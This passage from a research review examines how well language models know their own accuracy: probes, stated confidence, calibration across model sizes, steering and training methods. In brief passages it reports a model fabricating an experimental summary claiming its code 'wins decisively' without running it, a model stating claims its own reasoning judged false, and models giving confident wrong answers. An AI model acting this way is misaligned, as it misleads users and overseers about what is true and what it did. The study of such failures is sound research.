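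Knowing more facts can't be the only cause, though. The logic test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives the model all the premises it needs, yet the probe's accuracy rose from 89.8% at 0.6B to 95.0% at 4B. Larger models are also better at working out whether a conclusion follows, which raises the accuracy of a probe with fixed labels.

Wu and Wei's sycophancy task reuses the truth statements as claims by a user, but includes only those that a 0.5B model judged correctly in both the true and the false version. Probe error still fell with size in all five families. This would suggest that the improvement doesn't depend on learning new facts if the small model already knew these facts, but it may have known few of them. Only about 12% of the pairs passed the filter, while 25% would pass if a model answered yes or no at random.

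One of the studies with model-dependent labels is also an exception. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) generally improved with size, though fine-tuning may explain some of the gain.

A better test would be to train probes for both Gemma models on facts that both know and facts that neither knows. If the decline disappeared, the change in labels would be the likely cause. If it remained, the larger model's knowledge would be harder to read with a linear probe, as Aijaz and colleagues describe it.

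For now, the scaling law is weak evidence that self-knowledge improves with size. An overseer can expect truth probes on larger models to be better at checking claims from other sources, but little or no better at catching the model's own mistakes, where the labels depend on the model. Lie detection has a related problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that detectors of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models, but that detectors using hidden states or output probabilities became much weaker on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

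### Calibration at different sizes

Evidence on how probe calibration changes with size is scarce. None of the studies in the table above reports the ECE or Brier score of a probe at several model sizes within one family. Wu and Wei's formulas predict only AUROC. Calibration tended to improve with size for P(IK), but those models were fine-tuned.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) says that its probe's calibration "improves linearly with model size". The probe predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem once it has asked another model a question. However, the paper presents this result as a correlation between predicted and actual correctness, which doesn't measure calibration.

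*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors for two models, but they come from different families. It trains linear probes on 10,000 trivia questions. The probes read the hidden state after the model finishes reasoning and just before it answers. The paper tests the probes on new trivia questions and on EntityQ, a dataset not used in training.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-8B |
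|---|---|---|
| Probe ECE, trivia | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Probe ECE, EntityQ | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Probe Brier score, EntityQ | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Model accuracy, EntityQ | 26.7% | 20.7% |

The low ECEs on trivia are not very surprising, because this kind of training makes a probe's average prediction match the model's accuracy on the training questions, whatever the model's size. EntityQ is a harder test of calibration, because Qwen3-14B got 73% of the trivia questions right but only 27% of the EntityQ questions. The probe's ECE stayed almost the same, so its average prediction must have fallen along with the model's accuracy.

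The two probes' Brier scores are nearly identical, but the probe for Qwen, the larger model, was somewhat more informative. Always predicting a model's overall accuracy would score 0.196 for Qwen and 0.164 for Ministral, whose results are easier to predict because it is wrong more often. The probe reduced this score by 51% for Qwen and 42% for Ministral. A comparison of two models from different families is not enough to determine whether size was the reason.

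Too few labels could also distort a comparison across sizes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 600 examples per subject and averaged the results over five open models. Linear probes had the best calibration in every subject. Small neural networks had substantially higher calibration errors because they overfitted to accidental features of the training examples. Larger models usually have longer hidden states, which give even a linear probe more weights to fit. A study with few labels could therefore find worse calibration in larger models for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, so it should repeat the comparison with different numbers of labels.

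## What models say about their own confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes only a few extra tokens and requires no access to its hidden states or output probabilities, but the reply depends a lot on how one asks.

### Ways of asking

Researchers most often measure a model's stated confidence by asking it for a number. In the prompt Dai and Wang (2026) use in *Beyond 0–100*, the model answers a question and then gives an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Researchers divide the number by 100 and treat it as a probability.

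Other studies have the model choose from a few ordered labels or ratings. This gives a ranking, so researchers can compute an AUROC directly, but they must assign each label a probability before measuring calibration. Models also tend to leave some options unused. When Servajean and Servajean used a five-point scale, GPT-5 chose the lowest rating only once in each of two 10,000-trial tasks.

Models also hedge in ordinary prose, with phrases such as "it is likely that". A person or another model then has to judge how much doubt the phrase expresses. Some researchers check whether the hedge matches the model's internal uncertainty, rather than its accuracy. Liu and colleagues call this match faithful calibration and report that frontier models, both open and closed, largely lack it. A faithfully calibrated model can still be unreliable, because it will state a misconception firmly if its internal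 uncertainty about it is low.

Finally, a model can decline to answer. Whether it does depends on its confidence and on how much confidence it needs before answering, so two models with equal self-knowledge can decline at very different rates.

Researchers noticed early on that models' stated confidence was too high. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The effect of RLHF, a form of preference training, was less clear. It tended to damage the calibration of output probabilities, but Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models was often better calibrated than those probabilities. Liu and colleagues list RLHF as a possible cause of overconfidence, along with training data that rarely contain failures or expressions of doubt.

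### The choice of scale

Dai and Wang asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, grade-school math problems and TruthfulQA. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies.

| Model | Most common value | Top three values | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of replies) | 85% | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
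| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 90 (39%) | 82% | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 90 (36%) | 78% | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 |

Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of its replies, and 79% of those replies were right. This 21-point gap contributes 0.14 to its expected calibration error (ECE), nearly all of the total.

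The AUROCs are harder to accept. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it gave a confidence of 100 and on 78% of all its answers, so a confidence of 100 hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It gave 100 so often that the AUROC over all answers could be at most about 0.57, even if its other confidence scores ranked the remaining answers perfectly. The reported 0.79 is an average over three datasets, which might explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

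Dai and Wang then tried scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50 and compared them using the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by the model's skill at the task. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the information the model had when answering. The 0–20 scale gave the highest ratio for all six models and for Llama 3 8B, which they added as a check. Switching from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The 0–5 scale was the worst for every model.

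One possible reason is that 89% to 97% of replies on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five. The 0–20 scale has as many values as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, but it lacks familiar ones like 95 and 100 that a model may write out of habit.

Models' answers on unusual confidence scales are more evidence of habit. When Dai and Wang asked for a confidence rating between 3 and 38, each model still gave multiples of five at least 58% of the time, and 9% to 21% of replies were clearly outside the range. With a range of 60 to 100, models kept answering near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69.

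Part of that last drop may come from the measure. Dai and Wang rescale every reply to run from 0 to 1 and count it as high confidence if it exceeds a fixed cutoff, such as 0.9. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so a model that kept writing 95 would be reclassified from high to low confidence.

### Constant confidence in small models

If models mostly repeat a few high confidence scores, their calibration depends mainly on how often they are right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows this for eleven instruction-tuned models from three families. Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 for 1,271 science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the correct one originally came first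 in every question, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
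| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
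| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. ECE fell with model size because accuracy rose toward this nearly fixed level of confidence, not because larger models expressed more doubt.

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On ARC, this gives a rough estimate of 83% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 94% for the 14B model. Accuracy was 58 points higher in the larger model, while average confidence was about 11 points higher, so the larger model was better calibrated even though it expressed less doubt.

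Average confidence did seem to rise between the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models, though, from about 88% to 98% on ARC by the same calculation. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.0%, but ECE also rose slightly.

Gemma 3 12B resembles the hypothetical model that always states 90%. On ARC, its ECE was only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the wrong answers.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

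Someone with a few labeled questions can fix much of the calibration error without changing the model. Temperature scaling converts a stated confidence $c$ to log-odds and divides by a constant $T$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a stated confidence by a constant $T$. With $T = 10$, a stated 90% becomes 55%, but no positive value of $T$ can bring it below 50%. This is a problem for Qwen2.5 0.5B, which was right 22% of the time on TruthfulQA. Shen fitted temperature scaling and Platt scaling on 200 questions. Temperature scaling lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.631 to only 0.283. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can bring confidence below 50%, and it lowered ECE to 0.060.

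Neither correction changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. To show the practical effect, Shen looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate among released answers below 20%, with 95% statistical assurance. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold, and none had one that would keep the error rate below 10%.

Two of the three cases were Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on ARC, which met the 20% limit even without withholding any answers. In the third, Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, the threshold reduced errors from 21.5% to 14.2% by withholding 56% of the answers, including about half of the right ones.

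Confidence thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. With a threshold chosen on ARC to limit errors to 20%, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 96% of the TruthfulQA questions and got about half of those wrong. Its stated confidence barely changed on the harder questions.

### Frontier models on very hard questions

Developers of the strongest commercial models mostly don't publish the models' sizes, so we can only compare weaker models with stronger ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* contains 2,500 expert-written questions, and models must give a confidence with each answer. Its leaderboard reports root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE.

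In December 2026, leaderboard entries with accuracy below 10% had calibration errors of 69 to 89 percentage points. Among the ten most accurate entries, the errors ranged from 20 to 57 points, with no error listed for one entry. The top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points.

Most of this improvement probably has the same cause as in Shen's small models. For 46 of the 53 entries with a listed calibration error, accuracy and that error add up to between 75 and 98, whether the model is weak or strong. So as accuracy rises, calibration error mostly falls by a similar amount.

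But some models do state lower confidence. The entries in second and third place both got about 46% of the questions right, but their RMS calibration errors were 20 and 51, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus RMS error, so the better-calibrated entry stated at most about 67% confidence on average. Even 67% is too high for a model with 46% accuracy, but it is much lower than the small models' usual confidence.

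Question difficulty also matters a lot. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists results from February 2026 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 50 and Llama 4 Maverick had one of 83. On Dai and Wang's easier questions, Maverick was better calibrated than Gemini. Maverick got only 5.7% of the exam's questions right, so even moderate confidence would have been far too high.

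The exam probably exaggerates models' overconfidence somewhat. Its creators chose questions that earlier frontier models had failed, which favors questions that mislead models. According to the encyclopedia entry, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse also suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model loses credit for a confident right answer if the answer key is wrong. The leaderboard reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether better-calibrated models are also better at identifying their own errors.

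### Wrong answers and declined questions

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and lets models decline. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

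Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The other figures in this table are approximations derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

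*Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy but 15th on avoiding wrong answers. When Fable doesn't know an answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. Its predecessor did the same. The lowest hallucination rate in the current version of the benchmark is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show good self-knowledge, since a model can reach 0% by declining every question. In September 2026, a model with about 1 billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the previous version of the test. The net score is more informative, because a model that declines every question scores 0. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above 0. The top score is now 54, although the new version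 has dropped questions that had become too easy.

The net score still combines knowledge with self-knowledge. Separating them requires knowing how often a model would have been right on the questions it declined.

A model's willingness to answer can change between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, declined to answer the public AA-Omniscience questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 out of a perfect 1, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. A model that had only become more willing to guess would show the same pattern, so these results don't show that its self-knowledge improved.

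Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The Mythos 5.1 report describes a related problem. An early version of the model rewrote a computer game's opponent and told the user that the new version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although the model could not run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates hidden states into text, which described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". A model generates these descriptions, so they could be wrong, but the conversation confirms that no test was run.

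### Does discrimination improve with size?

Calibration clearly improves as models get larger, at least on questions of fixed difficulty. The evidence on discrimination is more mixed. In Shen's study, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.66 on ARC and from 0.48 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. The Llama models stayed close to chance from 1B to 8B. Gemma improved on TruthfulQA but not on ARC.

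Even the better results may depend on the prompt's wording. Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test with a reworded prompt on Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Their AUROCs had ranged from 0.49 to 0.63, but now all fell between 0.54 and 0.58. The largest model lost most of its advantage, while its median confidence stayed high.

Larger models show a more consistent improvement. In both of Dai and Wang's pairs, the larger model had a higher AUROC, by 0.04 for Llama 4 and 0.08 for Qwen3. The M-ratio also rose, from 0.76 to 0.82 for Llama 4 and from 0.62 to 0.78 for Qwen3. The problem with Gemini's AUROC is a reason to be careful with these numbers, but they agree with Pandey and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' stated confidence improved with size in all six comparisons.

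Servajean and Servajean's tests of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium provide better evidence that strong models' confidence ratings contain information. Each model completed at least 10,000 two-choice trials per task. The M-ratio was always between 0.5 and 1, and the model that was better at a task did not always have the higher ratio. GPT-5's d′ for detecting whether "the" had been deleted from a sentence was more than twice that of either other model, but its advantage in M-ratio on that task was too small to be conclusive.

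These results suggest that stated confidence is nearly useless for finding errors in models below about 2B parameters and moderately useful in some larger ones. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from size, since larger models are also better at the tasks and are often trained differently.

### Reasoning before stating confidence

Writing out a long chain of reasoning first could make a model's stated confidence more accurate, because the reasoning may include several approaches, reveal a contradiction or show that the model can't recall a necessary fact. But a long argument for a wrong answer may make that answer look well supported.

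In early results on Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had significantly lower calibration errors than earlier models. However, these models differed from their predecessors in more than their use of reasoning, and the result concerns only calibration.

Studies of discrimination are less favorable. Liu and colleagues describe work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to assess their answers. In some families, the smallest reasoning model was the best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training small models on larger models' reasoning also weakened this ability. Sha and colleagues tested only tasks of manipulating digits, so the results may not apply to factual questions. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Barkan and colleagues in which reasoning models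 were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models can reinforce their own errors while checking them, and that passages of apparent reflection often barely change the model's confidence. In studies of multi-turn debates, models began overconfident and became more certain as the debate went on.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Scale AI's. Reasoning can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy, partly by raising accuracy, while making the remaining errors harder to recognize. A fair test would give the same model the same questions with and without reasoning, and report AUROC as well as calibration error. It would also need to account for how reasoning changes which questions the model gets wrong.

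The reasoning text can also contain knowledge that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and the model did so more often than other recent Claude models. When system prompts called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, its reasoning text identified the claims as false, but the model made them anyway because it judged that the request would do little harm.

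## How internal signals become stated confidence

A model can contain a good estimate of its own accuracy and still state a bad one, because its later layers have to turn that estimate into words and may rely on a different signal. Researchers have traced part of this process for the simplest statement of doubt, "I don't know".

### Familiar names and refusals

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, split the hidden states of Gemma 2 models into thousands of features. Some features responded to names the model recognized, and others to names it didn't. When the researchers strengthened the recognition features, the chat model invented facts about unknown people and films instead of declining to answer. When they strengthened the features for unknown names, it declined to answer questions about famous people and films. They had found these features in the base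 model, which suggests that chat training used an existing mechanism.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favor declining are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names and answers suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model said he plays chess.

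A familiar name can also suppress the refusal when the model lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Anthropic attributes this to the model recognizing his name but failing to recall his papers. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that hallucinations about well-known people produce hidden states much like those of correct recall. The circuit uses familiarity as a substitute for correctness, which fails most often for people about whom the model has learned only a little.

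### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model needs to do more than recognize a name to state a confidence such as 85%. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why stated confidence differs so much from accuracy. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7B to 8B parameters. They used one prompt to get answers and a second prompt, which told the model not to solve the problem, to get confidence ratings.

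Each model answered every question 50 times, and a linear probe was then trained to predict its success rate on each question from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. On test questions, the two probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

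Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ align:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the accuracy and confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Perpendicular probes can still give related readings. Suppose the first two numbers in a hidden state are always equal. Two probes that each read only one of these numbers are perpendicular, but they always agree. Miao and Ungar therefore also removed sets of ten directions at a time. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, while the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions, so there was some overlap at certain layers.

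The overlap also depends on how one computes the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead of fitted probes, the cosine reached 0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when they asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in a single prompt. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they asked for the rating first and took the hidden states from the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so the reversal must come from the combined request.

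If a model's stated confidence barely tracks its accuracy, probes for the two will have little in common whatever the cause, so the near-zero cosine partly reflects that mismatch without explaining it. Changing the hidden states is a better way to find out what produces the stated number.

### Reading one direction and steering the other

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs. To find a vector for confidence, Miao and Ungar asked for confidence ratings with 11 versions of the prompt, most of which encouraged either more caution or less. For each question, they averaged the hidden states that led to ratings above 75% and subtracted the average for ratings below 25%. They then averaged these differences over all questions. Because both averages come from the same question, its difficulty cancels out, but the effect of the instructions doesn't, so the vector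 may partly represent being told to be cautious.

They then added the vector $v$, scaled to the typical size of a hidden state, with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

On math problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 18% at $\alpha = -0.75$, 45% without steering and 86% at $\alpha = 0.75$. A steering vector computed from math problems also moved Llama's average on trivia from 6% to 77% over the same range, but moved Qwen's only from 53% to 64%. Vectors from base models also changed the confidence of the instruction-tuned versions.

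*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds further evidence of a general confidence signal in three reasoning models, including Olmo 3 32B. It ranks phrases that introduce a proposed answer according to how much confidence the model states after them. The rankings are nearly the same whether the prompt asks for confidence as a number from 0 to 9, a number from 1 to 100, or a choice of low, medium and high.

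Miao and Ungar used both of their directions to correct stated confidence. The accuracy probe first predicts the model's chance of answering a question correctly. A curve fitted to other questions then gives the steering strength that produces that level of confidence on average. For example, if the probe predicts 30% for Llama on a math problem, the strength should be about −0.5, which produced an average stated confidence of 29%. The model then rates its confidence while steered at that strength. The table shows the ECE on math problems.

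| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Error divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, although its figures have a wider range. Each rating is an average over 50 replies, so a user who asked once would see a noisier number. The paper also reports no AUROC for the steered ratings, and ECE alone can't show whether they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since a model that always stated its overall accuracy would have an ECE near 0.

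Steering can make a model's stated confidence follow an accurate estimate. But a probe trained on labeled answers supplied that estimate, so the result doesn't show that the model can find it without help. Someone with access to the probe could show its prediction to the user directly.

### Confidence that affects behavior

A poor guide to correctness may still be a good guide to what a model will do. Before the steering experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma abstained, they asked four large models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. They recorded the probability of each chosen answer in the first round. In a separate pass, the model chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then fitted this formula to the model's decisions in the second round:

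$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty})$$

Confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as factors such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models after accounting for the answer's probability, even though it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence therefore contains some information about the model's decisions that the answer's probability lacks. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) likewise finds that stated confidence matches a model's willingness to commit to an answer better than it matches accuracy.

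These results may not apply to models that rarely abstain. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

Their steering vector may also contain a tendency to abstain, as well as confidence. It contrasts 25 questions on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with 25 on which the difference was small. All 50 answers were correct, so correctness can't explain the contrast. But they chose the questions partly by the probability of abstaining, so some of the vector's effect on abstention could come from that tendency rather than from confidence.

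### Well-ranked forecasts with inaccurate probabilities

Stated confidence sometimes distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones well but is still poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8B model trained to forecast news events. The model reads articles, reasons about them, and gives an answer with a probability. A probe on its hidden states late in the reasoning had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at about 75% came true only 44% of the time.

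But the AUROCs were practically equal, at 0.756 and 0.758, so the stated probabilities ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did. A correction fitted to past forecasts might therefore have removed much of the calibration error without access to hidden states, though it may not work on unfamiliar questions. On questions based on Al Jazeera articles, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.587, and the probe's ECE rose to 0.140.

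Two general-purpose models without this forecasting training showed a gap in both measures.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Some of the reasoning the probes read already contained the answer or a probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's AUROC lead was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which could be due to chance, and 0.110 for the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these results are little evidence that the lead grows with model size.

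The forecaster's confidence seems to form mostly before it reasons. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32B version answer immediately, its confidence ranked the questions in nearly the same order as it did after reasoning (correlation 0.90). The written reasoning was an incomplete record of what influenced the forecast. In 23% of the cases where removing an article clearly changed the 8B model's stated probability, the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation.

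### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, mostly between 3B and 9B parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. Training raised the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on test questions from 0.04 to 0.73.

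However, the method of reading confidence also changed. The first figure comes from numbers the models wrote, and the second from a probe trained together with small changes to the model's weights. With these changes the model could not answer questions, so the original model answered them. This shows that a model can learn to produce a good estimate, but not that it can learn to state one in normal use.

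The trained estimates also followed answer consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option. If $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over $M$ options, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Measuring a model's consistency by how concentrated its probabilities are across answer options is similar to using low semantic entropy as a sign of consistency in free-form answers. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88, but its accuracy is 1% if one of those three is correct.

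On medical questions about subjects absent from training, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones, confidence correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency more closely. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training data, the more confidence tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

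Yax and colleagues conclude that training teaches a model two skills. It learns early to detect how concentrated its answers are, and this works on any subject. Later, it learns where it tends to succeed, much as an outside observer could from a list of its results. Only the second skill can identify confident errors, and it works only on questions similar to the training data. A trained model's confidence could therefore look excellent on familiar tests but still fail to reflect repeated errors on new subjects.

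### Training at different sizes

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, compared training methods on Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. One method, GRPO, rewards only correct answers. RLCR also rewards accurate confidence. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$r = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. DCPO gives separate rewards for the answer and the confidence. Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, adds two special tokens, for high and low confidence, and uses their relative probability instead of having the model write a number. This is similar to how P(True) uses the probabilities of "true" and "false".

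The table shows AUROCs averaged over seven sets of math problems. The second row uses the untrained model's probabilities for each digit it could write, instead of the number it wrote.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated number | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| Untrained, digit probabilities | 0.717 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| GRPO, stated number | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| RLCR, stated number | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
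| DCPO, stated number | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.846 |
| CREDO, two special tokens | 0.905 | 0.884 | 0.933 |

Without RLCR training, the stated number became slightly less informative as model size increased, while the digit probabilities became more informative. Suppose a model gives "0.9" a probability of 95% after one answer and 55% after another, and gives "0.8" the remaining probability each time. It will often write 0.9 both times, although the averages are 0.895 and 0.855. The loss from writing a single number was 0.03 at 1.7B and 0.13 at 8B. After RLCR training, the loss was at most 0.03 at every size.

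Training improved stated confidence much more than size did. Even GRPO, which does not reward accurate confidence, raised the 8B model's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.820. Part of that gain may come from a change in which problems the model got wrong, since its accuracy also rose from 44% to 72%. None of the methods that train confidence shows a steady trend with size. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between sizes are weak evidence.

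Calibration transferred less well than discrimination from mathematics to programming. On programming problems, an 8B model trained with RLCR on programming had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.815. One trained on mathematics had a higher ECE, 0.228, but a similar AUROC, 0.792.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models on trivia with a different method, ESMA. Each round creates 32 copies of a model with small random changes to the weights. Every copy answers trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, says yes or no when asked whether it knows each answer. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matches whether the answer was right. ESMA then shifts the model's weights toward the changes that scored best and repeats the process 750 times.

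The main measure is d′, which compares how often a model says yes to questions it gets right (the hit rate) and to questions it gets wrong (the false-alarm rate):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

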